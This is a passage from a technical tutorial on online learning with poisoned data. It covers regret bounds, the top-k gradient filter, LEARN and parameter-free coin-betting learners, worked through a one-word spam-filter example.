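$$M\le L+\frac{R^2\|u\|^2}{2}+R\|u\|\sqrt{\frac{R^2\|u\|^2}{4}+L}.$$

With 100 fakes in the one-word example, $L=200$ and the Perceptron makes at most 214 mistakes on the whole stream. The corresponding limit for OGD is 400. But $L$ includes the comparator's loss on the poisoned messages, so this bound has the same weakness as the cruder one above.

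### From the stream to new messages

A filter also has to work on messages outside the stream. The risk $F(w)$ of a model $w$ is its expected loss on a new clean message. If the messages are independent draws from one distribution, a regret bound limits the risk of the averaged model $\bar w=\frac1T\sum_t w_t$. The argument, called online-to-batch conversion, has three steps.

1. The learner picks $w_t$ before message $t$ arrives, and the message is a fresh draw. The expected value of $f_t(w_t)$ therefore equals the expected risk of $w_t$.
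2. The expected loss of a fixed $u$ is $F(u)$ in every round. So the expected sum of $F(w_t)-F(u)$ equals the expected regret.
3. Since $F$ is convex, the risk of the averaged model is at most the average of the models' risks.

Together these give

$$\mathbb{E}[F(\bar w)]\le F(u)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Regret}_T(u)]}{T}.$$

In the running example, the averaged model's expected risk, meaning its average over many streams, is within 0.02 of the best possible. For losses between 0 and 1, *Online Learning* also gives a bound that holds with probability $1-\delta$, which adds a term of $2\sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)/T}$. For 95% confidence and 10,000 messages, that term is 0.054, which is larger than the regret term.

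Poisoning can break the first step. *Adaptive Weighted Averaging* (2026) states that each model must be independent of the data point it is evaluated on and of all later ones. A semi-online attacker knows the whole clean stream in advance, so their fake messages can make the model depend on later clean ones. Clean regret stays bounded, because that proof uses no probability, but we can no longer use it to infer the risk on new messages.

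Van Erven and colleagues extend the conversion to a setting where poison arrives at random. Each example comes from the clean distribution with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and from some other distribution with probability $\varepsilon$. Their proof replaces the loss with a modified one, which is zero on every poisoned example. The ordinary regret on the modified losses is then the clean regret. A model's expected modified loss is $(1-\varepsilon)F(w)$, since a draw is clean with probability $1-\varepsilon$. Applying the three steps and dividing by $1-\varepsilon$ gives

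$$\mathbb{E}[F(\bar w)-F(u)]\le\frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Clean regret}]}{(1-\varepsilon)T},$$

where $u$ is the model with the lowest risk on clean data. The result assumes nothing about the poisoned distribution, although a bound on clean regret may. With gradients of norm at most 1, $\varepsilon=0.01$ gives an excess risk of at most 0.04 and $\varepsilon=0.1$ gives 0.24, the same as the figures per clean round. A longer stream shrinks only the part that comes from $DG\sqrt{T}$, so with a fixed share of poison the bound never falls to zero.

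The random timing matters. In the attack at the start of this section, clean regret was 0.22 per clean message, but the averaged weight $\bar w$ was about $-0.60$, which has a loss of 0.40 on a new spam message, well above 0.24. The attacker chose the positions so that the weight was also bad in the poisoned rounds, and $\bar w$ includes those rounds. The learner can't leave them out because it doesn't know which they are.

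A small addition to the argument covers a fully online attacker, who fixes the positions beforehand and sees only the past. In each poisoned round, the risk of $w_t$ exceeds that of $u$ by at most $DG$, so the averaged model's expected excess risk is at most

$$\frac{DG\sqrt{T}+2kDG}{T}.$$

This is 0.06 for $k=100$ and 0.42 for $k=1{,}000$, just above the 0.40 that the attack achieves. It is a direct calculation, not a published result.

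### The averaged model and the last one

An online filter normally classifies the next message with its latest weights, and none of these bounds limits the error of those weights. With the step size $D/(G\sqrt{T})$, OGD can cross the whole allowed set in about $\sqrt{T}$ updates, so about $\sqrt{T}$ poisoned examples at the end of the stream can move the last model by up to $D$. This too is a direct calculation, not a published result.

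Suppose 9,900 genuine spam messages arrive first and 100 fakes come last. The weight is already at $-1$ when the fakes begin. It has the wrong sign after the 51st fake and reaches 1 after the last. The final filter classifies every spam message containing "prize" as valid, with a hinge loss of 2. Clean regret is still 25.5, the same as with no attack, because no clean message arrives after the fakes.

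The averaged weight is about $-0.988$, and its loss on a new spam message is 0.012. The fakes shift the average by only 0.01. In general, a final burst of $\sqrt{T}$ examples moves the average by at most about $D/(2\sqrt{T})$, because the weight is away from its earlier value for only a small part of the stream. If the step size is set for the length of the stream, the burst also makes up a smaller share of a longer stream, 1% of 10,000 messages but 0.1% of a million.

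Even without an attacker, the last model can be worse than the average of the models. *Stochastic Gradient Descent for Non-smooth Optimization* (2012) described returning the last model as a very common heuristic and left open whether it was justified for strongly convex problems. *Tight Analyses for Non-Smooth Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018) showed that it is not optimal for those problems. It also showed that for general convex losses with bounded gradients, the last model's error can be of order $\log(T)/\sqrt{T}$, while averaging achieves $1/\sqrt{T}$.

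*New Bounds for the Last Iterate of the Stochastic subGradient Method* (Beretta, Cesari and colleagues, 2026) proves that the extra logarithm can appear even when the model is a single number, with a fixed step size $\eta$ of order $1/\sqrt{T}$. It concludes that averaging is "not just a proof device". The bad case resembles a late attack: when $j$ steps remain, a rare burst of noise can push the model off by an amount of order $\eta j$, too far for it to recover in time. The burst has a probability of order $1/j^2$, so it adds about $\eta/j$ to the expected error, and summing over $j$ produces the logarithm. If the noise has the same distribution at every step and for every model, the logarithm disappears. An attacker who can choose the timing does not have to rely on rare events, so the last model's error can be of order $DG$ instead of $DG\log(T)/\sqrt{T}$.

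Keeping a running average takes almost no extra computation, but it makes the filter slow to follow real changes in the mail. A compromise is to average only the most recent models, and the length of the window determines how far a late burst can move the average. After the 100 fakes, an average over the last 5,000 weights has moved by 0.02, and an average over the last 200 has moved by about 0.5. *Online Learning* describes choosing a single model another way, by testing all the candidates on held-out data and keeping the best. On a poisoned stream, that works only if the held-out data are clean enough to rank the candidates.

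## How can a learner discard extreme examples without knowing which are poisoned?

OGD's clean regret bound, $DG\sqrt{T}+kDG$, holds only if every poisoned gradient has norm at most $G$. A learner that knows the largest clean norm can enforce this by skipping any round with a larger gradient, because such a round must be poisoned. Learners often don't know this norm. The top-k filter of van Erven and colleagues needs only an upper bound $k$ on the number of poisoned rounds, and it works however large the poisoned gradients are.

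### How one message can stall a learner

Suppose the one-word filter records how often "prize" appears in a message, not just whether it appears. The norm of the hinge-loss gradient then equals the count whenever the loss is positive. Every genuine message is spam and contains the word once. The attacker sends only the first message in the stream, which repeats "prize" 1,000 times and is falsely labelled "valid".

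Suppose the learner doesn't know $G$ and uses the adaptive step size $\eta_t=D/\sqrt{2\sum_{s\le t}\|g_s\|^2}$ with $D=2$. The fake message's gradient of 1,000 makes the first step size about 0.0014, but the step still moves the weight from 0 to its upper limit, 1. The sum of squares then stays above a million, so each genuine message moves the weight back by only about 0.0014. The weight needs about 1,400 messages to reach $-1$, and the clean regret is also about 1,400. Without the fake, the first genuine message would have moved the weight to $-1$, and the clean regret would have been 1.

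A fixed step size of 0.02 limits the damage from one such fake, because 100 genuine messages can bring the weight back. But 100 fakes spread evenly over 10,000 messages would keep the weight moving between 1 and $-1$ for the whole stream. The average clean loss would be about 1, which is no better than that of a filter that ignores the word.

Van Erven and colleagues point out that many of the methods that work best in practice adapt to the gradients they observe and share this weakness. One is AdaGrad, which adapts its step size separately for each weight.

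### The top-k filter

The top-k filter skips gradients that are too long, using a threshold based on the $(k+1)$-th largest norm so far. Zhang and Cutkosky note that a single corrupted gradient ruins a threshold based on the largest past norm, since everything shorter then passes. The filter keeps a list of the $k+1$ largest norms so far, which starts as all zeros. In each round it does the following.

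1. If the new norm exceeds the smallest entry on the list, it replaces that entry.
2. If the new norm is more than twice the smallest entry on the updated list, the filter skips the round.
3. Otherwise the filter passes the round to a base learner, such as OGD.

The base learner behaves as if skipped rounds had never happened, although their norms stay on the list. With $k=1$ and gradient norms 1, 1, 50, 1 and 1.5, the filter works like this:

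| Round | Norm | List after update | Twice the smallest entry | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | skip |
| 2 | 1 | 1, 1 | 2 | pass |
| 3 | 50 | 1, 50 | 2 | skip |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 50 | 2 | pass |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.5, 50 | 3 | pass |

The 50 stays on the list but can't raise the threshold by itself. If a gradient of norm 40 came next, the list would become 40 and 50, and the round would pass. So $k$ has to be at least the true number of poisoned rounds.

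The filter skips round 1 because the list still contains a zero. With $k=100$ it skips the first 100 non-zero gradients, even if no one is attacking. On a stream of genuine spam, the one-word filter would stay at a weight of 0 and lose 1 on each of those messages. On the stream with the 1,000-fold fake, however, $k=1$ is enough. The filter skips the fake and passes the first genuine message, so the clean regret is 1 instead of about 1,400.

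### The guarantee and its proof

Let $G$ now be the largest gradient norm among the clean rounds only. Let $B_T(G)$ be the base learner's regret bound when no gradient it receives is longer than $G$. The base learner must achieve this bound without being told $G$, as OGD does with the adaptive step size above. If at most $k$ rounds are poisoned, then

$$\text{Clean regret}\le B_T(2G)+4DG(k+1).$$

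The proof bounds the sum of $\langle g_t,w_t-u\rangle$ over the clean rounds, which is at least the clean regret.

1. **No gradient that passes is longer than $2G$.** While the list still contains a starting zero, only a zero gradient can pass. After that it holds $k+1$ observed norms, of which at most $k$ are poisoned. At least one is clean, so the smallest is at most $G$ and the threshold is at most $2G$.

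2. **The clean rounds that pass contribute at most $B_T(2G)+2DGk$.** The base learner's bound covers all the rounds that pass. Up to $k$ of these are poisoned, and removing each one raises the sum by at most $2G\times D$.

3. **The clean rounds that the filter skips contribute at most $2DG(k+1)$.** Each contributes at most $D\|g_t\|$, so it is enough to limit the sum of their norms. Once the filter has seen $k+1$ norms above $G/2$, its threshold is above $G$ and it skips no more clean rounds. It therefore skips at most $k+1$ clean rounds with norms between $G/2$ and $G$, which add up to at most $(k+1)G$. By the same argument, it skips at most $k+1$ with norms between $G/4$ and $G/2$, which add up to at most $(k+1)G/2$, and so on. The total is at most
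$$(k+1)G\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\dots\right)=2(k+1)G.$$

Adding the last two contributions gives slightly less than the stated bound.

The third step depends on the factor of 2 in the skipping rule. Suppose the filter instead skipped every norm above the smallest entry, and the clean norms rose from 1 to 1.001 to 1.002 and so on. With $k=1$, each new norm would be the largest so far and the smallest entry would be the one before it, so the filter would skip every round. With the factor of 2, the filter can keep skipping clean rounds only if their norms keep doubling, which they can't do for long without exceeding $G$.

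### What not knowing G costs

For OGD with the adaptive step size, van Erven and colleagues derive

$$\text{Clean regret}\le 2DG\left(\sqrt{T}+2k+\sqrt{k}+2\right).$$

With $D=2$, $G=1$, $T=10{,}000$ and $k=100$, this bound is $4\times(100+200+10+2)=1{,}248$, or about 0.13 per clean round. A learner that knew $G$ could skip every gradient longer than $G$ and use the earlier bound of 400, or 0.04 per clean round. With $k=1{,}000$, the bounds are about 8,530 for a learner that doesn't know $G$ and 2,200 for one that does. The larger bound is 0.95 per clean round, barely below the loss of a filter that ignores the word.

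Both bounds are of order $DG(\sqrt{T}+k)$, so not knowing $G$ costs only a constant factor.

A brute-force alternative would run a separate learner for every possible set of clean rounds and combine their predictions. The running example has more than $10^{200}$ such sets. Even with unlimited computing power, combining the learners would add regret of order $\sqrt{kT\ln(T/k)}$, which is about 2,100 here, compared with 808 for the filter's term, $4DG(k+1)$. Existing ways of combining learners also require the range of the losses to be known.

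Updating the filter's list also takes only order $\log k$ time per round. Zhang and Cutkosky later reduced the memory from $k+1$ numbers to a threshold and a counter. Their version shortens a gradient above the threshold to the threshold's length instead of skipping the round, and doubles the threshold after every $k+1$ such gradients. For example, with $k=1$, a starting threshold of 1 and gradient norms of 1, 1, 50, 1 and 1.5, it shortens the gradients of norm 50 and 1.5 to norm 1, then doubles the threshold to 2.

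If the starting threshold $\tau$ is at most $G$, the threshold never exceeds $4G$, and the method shortens at most $(k+1)\lceil\log_2(8G/\tau)\rceil$ gradients. For $k=100$, $G=1$ and $\tau=1/8$, this bound is 606. Lowering the starting threshold increases the bound only logarithmically. The learner still needs to know $k$.

### Curved losses

With $\mu$-strongly convex losses and steps of $1/(\mu t)$, the filter gives

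$$\text{Clean regret}\le\frac{2G^2}{\mu}(1+\ln T)+\frac{5\tilde G^2}{2\mu}(k+1).$$

Here $\tilde G$ is $2G$ plus the largest gradient norm at the comparator $u$, counting only rounds where the learner's own gradient has norm at most $2G$. The first term grows much more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$, so even a number of poisoned rounds of order $\log T$ can noticeably affect the bound.

The second term can be very large. For the one-word filter with a penalty of $\mu=0.1$, $G$ is 1.1 and $\tilde G$ can be 3.3. With $k=100$ and $T=10{,}000$, the first term is 247 and the second is about 27,500, which is more than the largest possible clean regret. The second term is this large because the last step of the proof replaces the distance between $w_t$ and $u$ with the limit $\tilde G/\mu=33$, although the two weights are never more than 2 apart.

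Keeping $D$ in that step gives a much better bound,

$$\frac{2G^2}{\mu}(1+\ln T)+4DG(k+1)+\frac{\mu D^2k}{2},$$

which is $247+889+20=1{,}156$. The bound for general convex losses is 1,373 with the same $G$, so curvature helps only a little. Most of the total comes from the poisoned rounds, and curvature does not remove that part.

### Poison of ordinary size

The filter screens messages by the size of their gradients, which does not show whether their labels are true. In the earlier attack with 1,000 mislabelled messages, every fake has a gradient of size 1, the same as a genuine message, so all the fakes pass once the list is full. The bound still holds because each fake can do only limited harm, but the filter does not reduce that harm.

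An attacker can even go slightly beyond the ordinary size. If genuine messages contain "prize" once, a fake that contains it twice has a norm of 2, which is not more than twice the smallest entry. It passes, and with a fixed step size it undoes the effect of two genuine messages. (This stops working once the weight reaches 0.5, where the fake's hinge loss is zero.)

Some attacks do need more poisoned rounds to get past the filter. One of Nelson and colleagues' dictionary emails, for example, would stand out among ordinary mail. To get its 98,568 words past the filter, the attacker could split them into 247 emails of up to 400 words, which would take 247 poisoned rounds instead of one.

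Skipping large gradients can also remove useful data. The regret bound holds simultaneously for every choice of up to $k$ rounds to count as poisoned. Suppose a stream contains 60 fake emails and 40 genuine newsletters that are far longer than the other mail. With $k=100$, we can count the newsletters as poisoned too, which makes $G$ smaller and the bound tighter, but it no longer limits the learner's errors on newsletters.

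In some streams, the large gradients carry nearly all the information. *Parameter-Free Dynamic Regret under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) studies random noise instead of poisoning, but one of its hard cases is such a stream. The learner usually receives a gradient of zero, and with a small probability $q$ it receives the true gradient multiplied by $1/q$. These gradients are correct on average, but a filter that skipped the large ones would leave the learner with only zeros.

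### Targets that move

If the clean data drift, the comparator can be the best model for each round, $w_t^*$, instead of a fixed $u$. The resulting measure is clean dynamic regret:

$$\sum_{t\notin I}\bigl(f_t(w_t)-f_t(w_t^*)\bigr).$$

Barik and colleagues extend the top-k filter to this measure. When the comparator moves, the squared distance in the OGD proof can grow by at most $3D$ times the length of the move. With $V_T$ for the total length of all the moves, the result is

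$$2G\sqrt{(3DV_T+D^2)T}+2DGk+2DG(k+1).$$

In the running example with $k=100$, the bound is 1,204 if the best weight never moves. If the best weight crosses the whole set five times, $V_T$ is 10 and the bound is 2,404. The step size in the proof depends on both $V_T$ and $G$, so the learner would need to know $G$ after all.

Noise also counts as movement, even when nothing drifts. Suppose 10,000 messages contain "prize", with 500 genuinely valid ones scattered among 9,500 spam. The best weight is 1 for a valid message and $-1$ for spam, so each valid message adds 4 to $V_T$, for a total of 2,000. The first term of the bound is then about 21,900, which exceeds the largest possible regret of 20,000. The measure is informative only when the best model mostly stays the same from one clean example to the next.

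### LEARN: shrinking gradients when the loss is large

Barik and colleagues' own method, LEARN, does not need to know $k$ and has no threshold. It runs OGD on a modified loss,

$$h_t(w)=-a\ln\left(e^{-f_t(w)/a}+b\right),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. The gradient of $h_t$ is the gradient of $f_t$ multiplied by

$$\frac{e^{-f_t(w)/a}}{b+e^{-f_t(w)/a}},$$

which falls towards zero as the loss grows. Take the squared error with $a=2$ and $b=e^{-2}$. An error of 1 has an ordinary gradient of 2, which LEARN reduces to about 1.6. An error of 3 has a gradient of 6, reduced to about 0.46, and for an error of 10 almost nothing remains of the original 20.

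The modified loss is not convex, but it has the same minimum as $f_t$ and no other flat points, a property called invexity. The regret proof can therefore still use the convexity of $f_t$ by dividing by the multiplier to recover the original gradient. If the learner's loss in clean rounds is at most $B$, this division introduces a factor of at most $1+be^{B/a}$.

The theorem assumes that every loss is non-negative and $\mu$-strongly convex. Gradients may grow at most linearly with distance from the round's best model, and losses in poisoned rounds may be unbounded. On a bounded set, these assumptions give the earlier rate of $\sqrt{V_TT}+k$. LEARN doesn't require $k$ as an input, but its step size depends on $V_T$, which measures how far the target moves.

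A second version removes the limit on the set. It runs many copies of LEARN with different step sizes and limits on the weights, then averages their models. Its rate is $\sqrt{V_TT}+V_T+\sqrt{T\log T}+k$, and its step sizes can be chosen without knowing $V_T$.

These rates leave out constants that can be very large. With $a=2$ and $b=e^{-2}$, the factor $1+be^{B/a}$ is 2 for $B=4$ but almost 3,000 for $B=20$. A larger $a$ reduces this factor but increases another constant, which multiplies $k$ and is at least $4a^2/(\mu^2b)$. Barik and colleagues' experiments use curvature $\mu=10^{-4}$, so with $a=b=1$ that constant is at least 400 million. The theorem therefore shows how regret grows with $k$ and $T$, but it is not useful for certifying a particular filter.

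The exponential factor reflects a real difficulty in telling a false example from a bad model. Either can cause a large loss, and LEARN shrinks the gradient in both cases. If the model starts far from the right answer, the learner nearly ignores the genuine examples that would correct it.

In experiments, Barik and colleagues compared LEARN with plain OGD, the top-k filter, and a top-k filter that was given only three-quarters of the true $k$. With no outliers, LEARN had much higher regret than the others, most of it from the early rounds. As the number of outliers increased, the other methods got much worse, while LEARN's regret stayed roughly the same up to $k=T^{2/3}$, about 460 in the 10,000-round classification test. The outliers in that test were flipped labels, which a filter based on gradient size is poorly suited to catching. When a quarter of the rounds were outliers, regret kept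 growing for every method.

Shortening large gradients is another way to cope with drift. *Online robust non-stationary estimation* (Sankararaman and Narayanaswamy, 2023) proves that, for strongly convex losses, a suitably tuned learner that does this can handle drift, heavy-tailed clean data and arbitrary corruption at the same time, without knowing the distribution of the data.

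## What goes wrong when the model's parameters are unbounded?

Most practical models have no fixed limit on their weights. People rarely restrict the weights in logistic regression, for example. The bound $DG(\sqrt{T}+k)$ then gives no guarantee, because $D$ is infinite. Limiting the weights to a very large set doesn't help much. With $D=1{,}000$, $G=1$, $T=10{,}000$ and $k=100$, the bound is 200,000, while a filter with all its weights at zero has a total hinge loss of only 10,000.

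A comparator-adaptive bound replaces $D$ with $\|u\|$, the size of the comparator, and holds for every $u$ at once. Some learners achieve such a bound on accurate data, but a few false gradients can move their parameters very far from good values.

### Learning as betting

OGD can run without a limit on the weights. If it starts at zero, the earlier proof bounds its regret against a comparator $u$ by $\|u\|^2/(2\eta)+\eta G^2T/2$. The best step size is $\|u\|/(G\sqrt{T})$, but $\|u\|$ is unknown in advance. With $\eta=1/(G\sqrt{T})$, the bound is $\frac12(1+\|u\|^2)G\sqrt{T}$, which grows with the square of $\|u\|$.

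Orabona and Pál (2016), in *Coin Betting and Parameter-Free Online Learning*, avoid the step size altogether by treating learning as a series of bets. The learner starts with an imaginary wealth $\varepsilon$ and stakes a fraction $\beta_t$ of its current wealth in each round. For a single weight and gradients between $-1$ and 1,

$$w_t=\beta_t\,\text{Wealth}_{t-1},\qquad \beta_t=-\frac1t\sum_{i<t}g_i,\qquad \text{Wealth}_t=\text{Wealth}_{t-1}-g_tw_t.$$

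This is called the KT bettor because it uses Krichevsky and Trofimov's estimate of a coin's bias. If past gradients have mostly pointed one way, the learner bets a large fraction of its wealth that the next one will too. With $\varepsilon=1$ and a gradient of $-1$ in every round, the weights are as follows.

| Round | Fraction staked | Wealth before the round | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
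| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3/4 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 4/5 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 9/10 | 95 | 85 |

The KT bettor's weight nearly doubles each round and passes a million in round 25. OGD with a step size of 0.01 would have reached 0.24 by then. This fast growth lets the KT bettor compete with distant comparators. Its regret is of order $\|u\|\sqrt{T\ln(1+\|u\|T)}$ for every $u$, with no tuning. *Online Learning* calls an algorithm parameter-free if it matches the best possible bound for all comparators in this way, up to logarithmic factors.

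A learner whose regret against the zero model never exceeds $\varepsilon$ can never lose more than $\varepsilon$ in total, so it can stake at most its current wealth. That wealth can at most double each round, so the learner's weight in round $t$ is at most $\varepsilon 2^{t-1}$.

### Twenty false gradients

Zhang and Cutkosky ran the KT bettor on the loss $|w-1|$ for 400 rounds. The best weight is 1, and the learner settled close to it. In rounds 300 to 319, they reversed the sign of every gradient the learner received. The weight moved away from 1 exponentially fast, and the regret was high.

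With $\varepsilon=1$, the wealth is about 6 around round 300, and the weight alternates between roughly 0.9 and 1.1. Suppose the reversals begin when the weight is 1.09. The true gradient would lower the weight, but the reversed one counts as a winning bet, so the learner bets more. After 20 reversals, the wealth is about 250 and the weight is 58. The true gradients then take 17 rounds to bring the weight back below 1. The learner's total loss over the 400 rounds is about 500, compared with 58 without the attack and 400 for a fixed weight of 0.

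If the reversals begin when the weight is just below 1, they push it towards 0 instead, and the loss is at most 1 per round. An attacker who can see the weight would avoid starting the reversals then.

OGD with a step size of 0.05 is much less fragile here. Twenty reversed gradients move its weight from about 1 to about 2, and the detour adds about 20 to its total loss. But it would need 20,000 rounds to reach a weight of 1,000.

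Zhang and Cutkosky then varied the number of reversals, $k$, from 20 to 70, with $T=k^2$ each time, and compared the regret with and without the attack. In a bounded set, $k=\sqrt{T}$ reversals only double the regret bound, whatever the length of the stream. For the KT bettor, the ratio of regret with the attack to regret without it grew as $k$ increased.

### Counting corruption

Let $\tilde g_t$ be the gradient the learner receives and $g_t$ the true one. Corruption has two natural measures, the number of false gradients and the total deviation used earlier for altered examples:

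$$k_{\text{count}}=\#\{t:\tilde g_t\ne g_t\},\qquad k_{\text{deviation}}=\frac1G\sum_t\|\tilde g_t-g_t\|.$$

Zhang and Cutkosky cover both with a single number $k$ that satisfies two conditions. At most $k$ rounds may have a change of size $G$ or more, and

$$\frac1G\sum_t\min\bigl(\|\tilde g_t-g_t\|,\,G\bigr)\le k.$$

Both measures satisfy these conditions, so a bound in terms of $k$ holds for whichever is smaller. $k$ can also be smaller than either. Suppose $G=1$ and an attacker changes one gradient by 1,000 and each of the other 9,999 by 0.01. The count is 10,000 and the deviation is about 1,100, but $k=101$ is enough.

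### Clipping and a penalty on record weights

We assume for now that the learner knows $G$ and $k$. Zhang and Cutkosky first clip every gradient longer than $G$, shortening it to length $G$ without changing its direction. The true gradient is never longer than $G$, so clipping can't move the received gradient further from it. In total, the clipped gradients $\hat g_t$ differ from the true ones by at most $2kG$.

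In a bounded set this would be enough, but here the learner multiplies each error by a weight that may be huge. So the base learner also receives a regulariser, a penalty $r_t(w)$ on large weights. The regret is then at most the base learner's regret plus the error, minus the correction, plus the bias:

| Part | Formula | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Base learner's regret | $\sum_t\bigl(\langle\hat g_t,w_t-u\rangle+r_t(w_t)-r_t(u)\bigr)$ | order $\varepsilon G+\lVert u\rVert G\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithms |
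| Error | $\sum_t\langle g_t-\hat g_t,w_t\rangle$ | at most $2kG\max_t\lVert w_t\rVert$ |
| Correction | $\sum_t r_t(w_t)$ | must be large enough to cancel the error |
| Bias | $\sum_t r_t(u)-\sum_t\langle g_t-\hat g_t,u\rangle$ | at most $2kG\lVert u\rVert+\sum_t r_t(u)$ |

The penalties on the learner's own weights must add up to about $2kG\max_t\|w_t\|$, while the penalties on $u$ must stay near $kG\|u\|$. A constant penalty of $2kG\|w\|$ in every round would meet the first requirement but add $2kG\|u\|T$ to the bias. The regulariser therefore has to charge mainly for new records. Let $S_t=\alpha^p+\sum_{i\le t}\|w_i\|^p$, where $\alpha$ is a small constant and $p=\ln T$. For weights no larger than the current one,

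$$r_t(w)=\frac{c\,\|w\|^p}{S_t^{1-1/p}},$$

and beyond that point $r_t$ continues as a straight line. Since $\|w_t\|^p=S_t-S_{t-1}$, the learner's own penalty is at least $c\,(S_t^{1/p}-S_{t-1}^{1/p})$. These differences telescope, so the correction is at least

$$c\,(S_T^{1/p}-\alpha)\ge c\,\bigl(\max_t\|w_t\|-\alpha\bigr).$$

With $c=2kG$ and $\alpha=\varepsilon/k$, it cancels all but $2\varepsilon G$ of the error. (Zhang and Cutkosky set $c=kG$. But a reversed gradient of length $G$ has an error of $2G$ and adds only 1 to $k$, so the factor of 2 is needed. The order of the bound is the same.)

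If the weight stays at size $v$ for 10,000 rounds, the total penalty is about $16cv$, compared with $10{,}000cv$ for a constant penalty of $c\|w\|$ per round.

Zhang and Cutkosky's *Parameter-free Regret in High Probability with Heavy Tails* (2022) introduced this regulariser for random noise. Noise that averages to zero is also dangerous when the learner multiplies it by exponentially large weights.

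The slope of $r_t$ is of order $kG$, so a standard base learner that treated it as part of the gradient would have regret of order $\|u\|kG\sqrt{T}$. Zhang and Cutkosky instead use a base learner that takes the formula for $r_t$ into account when it computes the next weights, so only the clipped gradients contribute to its regret.

### What the bound guarantees

Together, the four parts give a regret on the true losses of order

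$$\varepsilon G+\|u\|G(\sqrt{T}+k),$$

up to logarithms. As in a bounded set, corruption up to $k=\sqrt{T}$ does not change the order of the bound.

The logarithms are large, however. For $T=10{,}000$, $k=100$, $G=1$, $\varepsilon=1$ and $\|u\|=1$, the proven limit on $\sum_t r_t(u)$ is about $1{,}200c$, or 245,000, but $u$ can't beat the zero model by more than 10,000 on such a stream. With a million rounds and the same $k$, the limit is about 544,000 against a possible advantage of a million, so the bound starts to be informative. The proof may well overstate the true regret, but it gives no useful guarantee for a small filter.

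No algorithm can improve on the order $\|u\|G(\sqrt{T}+k)$ in general. In the lower-bound construction, the learner receives $k$ gradients of zero and then $T-k$ gradients chosen by coin flips. The true gradients in the first $k$ rounds all have the sign that turns out to be more common among the later flips. The learner can't predict this sign, so its expected loss is zero. A comparator of size $\|u\|$ with the opposite sign gains $k\|u\|$ in the first $k$ rounds and, in expectation, at least $\|u\|\sqrt{(T-k)/16}$ in the rest. For $T=10{,}000$, $k=100$ and $\|u\|=1$, the expected regret is at least about 125.

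Against the zero model, the regret is of order $\varepsilon G$ however large $k$ is. The bias disappears because $r_t(0)=0 $ and all its other terms contain $u$. The correction still cancels the error, and the base learner's regret against zero is also of order $\varepsilon G$. Zhang and Cutkosky suggest letting zero stand for a default action, so that the learner never does much worse than the default. This guarantee holds only if the $k$ given to the learner is a true upper limit. A large $k$ also means a strong penalty, so the learner is safe partly because it hardly moves from the default.

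### When the learner doesn't know G

*Gradient-Variation Regret Bounds for Unconstrained Online Learning* (2026) calls a learner Lipschitz-adaptive if it achieves its bound without being given $G$. When the data is accurate, such a learner can clip at the largest gradient norm seen so far, and the largest norm in the stream is available by the end. If some of the data is corrupted, the largest accurate gradient norm can't be determined even then, because the longest gradients may come from corrupted data.

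Zhang and Cutkosky use the doubling threshold described in the previous section, which limits how many genuine gradients the learner shortens. The regulariser is a harder problem, since its coefficient $c$ was proportional to $G$. They add a quadratic penalty, which eventually outgrows the error whatever $G$ is. For any weight of size $x$,

$$kGx-kx^2\le\frac{kG^2}{4},$$

so the part of the error that remains is of order $kG^2$. In exchange, the bias grows by order $k\|u\|^2$.

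Applying a penalty of $k\|w\|^2$ in every round would add $Tk\|u\|^2$ to the bias. The algorithm therefore applies a quadratic penalty only when it clips a gradient or when the weight has more than doubled in size since the last such doubling. A weight that grows exponentially could produce about $T$ doublings, so the penalty's coefficient shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ at the $n$-th doubling, which keeps the sum of the coefficients near $k$. A small amount of the earlier regulariser handles a leftover logarithmic term.

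Not knowing $G$ adds a term of $(\|u\|^2+G^2)k$ to the regret bound, up to logarithms. Unlike $\|u\|G$, this term depends on the units of the data. For emails of up to 400 distinct words, $G=20$. With $\|u\|=1$, $T=10{,}000$ and $k=100$, the main term is 4,000 and the extra term is 40,100. Dividing the word vectors by 20 gives $G=1$ and $\|u\|=20$ and changes neither term. Dividing by $\sqrt{20}$ instead makes $G$ and $\|u\|$ equal and reduces the extra term to 4,000, but choosing that scale requires knowing both.

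A different setting of the penalties gives a smaller regret bound against the zero model, but adds a term of order $\|u\|^2k^2$ for other comparators. Zhang and Cutkosky describe the regret against zero as constant, although their stated bound still contains $kG$. Their general theorem allows the record weight to start at $\varepsilon/k$ instead of 1, which removes that term. They leave open whether the factor of $k$ in the added term for other comparators is necessary.

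### Work from 2026

*Dynamic Regret in Outlier-Oblivious Online Optimization using Nonconvex Robust Losses* (Barik, Krishna and Tan, 2026) gives the published version of LEARN and states that its bound for unbounded sets is tight up to logarithms. But the constants still include $e^{B/a}$, where $B$ in this setting is the largest loss the learner itself incurs in a clean round. If the weights grow without limit, $B$ grows with them, so the bound is useful only when the weights stay bounded.

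The problem is much easier when the learner knows roughly how far away the best model lies. In *Last-Iterate Convergence of Clipped SGD with Linear Decay*, Jiang, Bai and Li (2026) study how to minimise one fixed, smooth convex function from noisy gradients, without restricting the parameters to a bounded set. An adversary may inspect each gradient and replace up to $q$ of them. The learner knows $q$ and a distance $R$ within which the best model lies. It clips every gradient and takes steps no longer than $R/(128(q+\ell))$, where $\ell=\ln(8/\delta)$, so $q$ false gradients can move the model by less than $R/128$ in total. With probability $1-\delta$, the model always stays within $2R$ of the best one.

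Their bound covers the last model, not just an average. The steps shrink linearly towards zero, which limits the effect of a late burst of false gradients, but a filter that must keep adapting can't use such a schedule. If the noise has variance at most $\sigma^2$ and the gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the last model's error is of order

$$LR^2\,\frac{q+\ell}{T}+\sigma R\sqrt{\frac{q+\ell}{T}}.$$

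The constant on the first term is 1,024, while the starting model's error is at most $LR^2/2$. The bound therefore improves on the starting model only if $q+\ell$ is below $T/2{,}048$. At 95% confidence, 10,000 gradients are too few to meet this condition, and a million meet it only if no more than about 480 are false.

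## Can a learner withstand a fixed share of poisoned examples?

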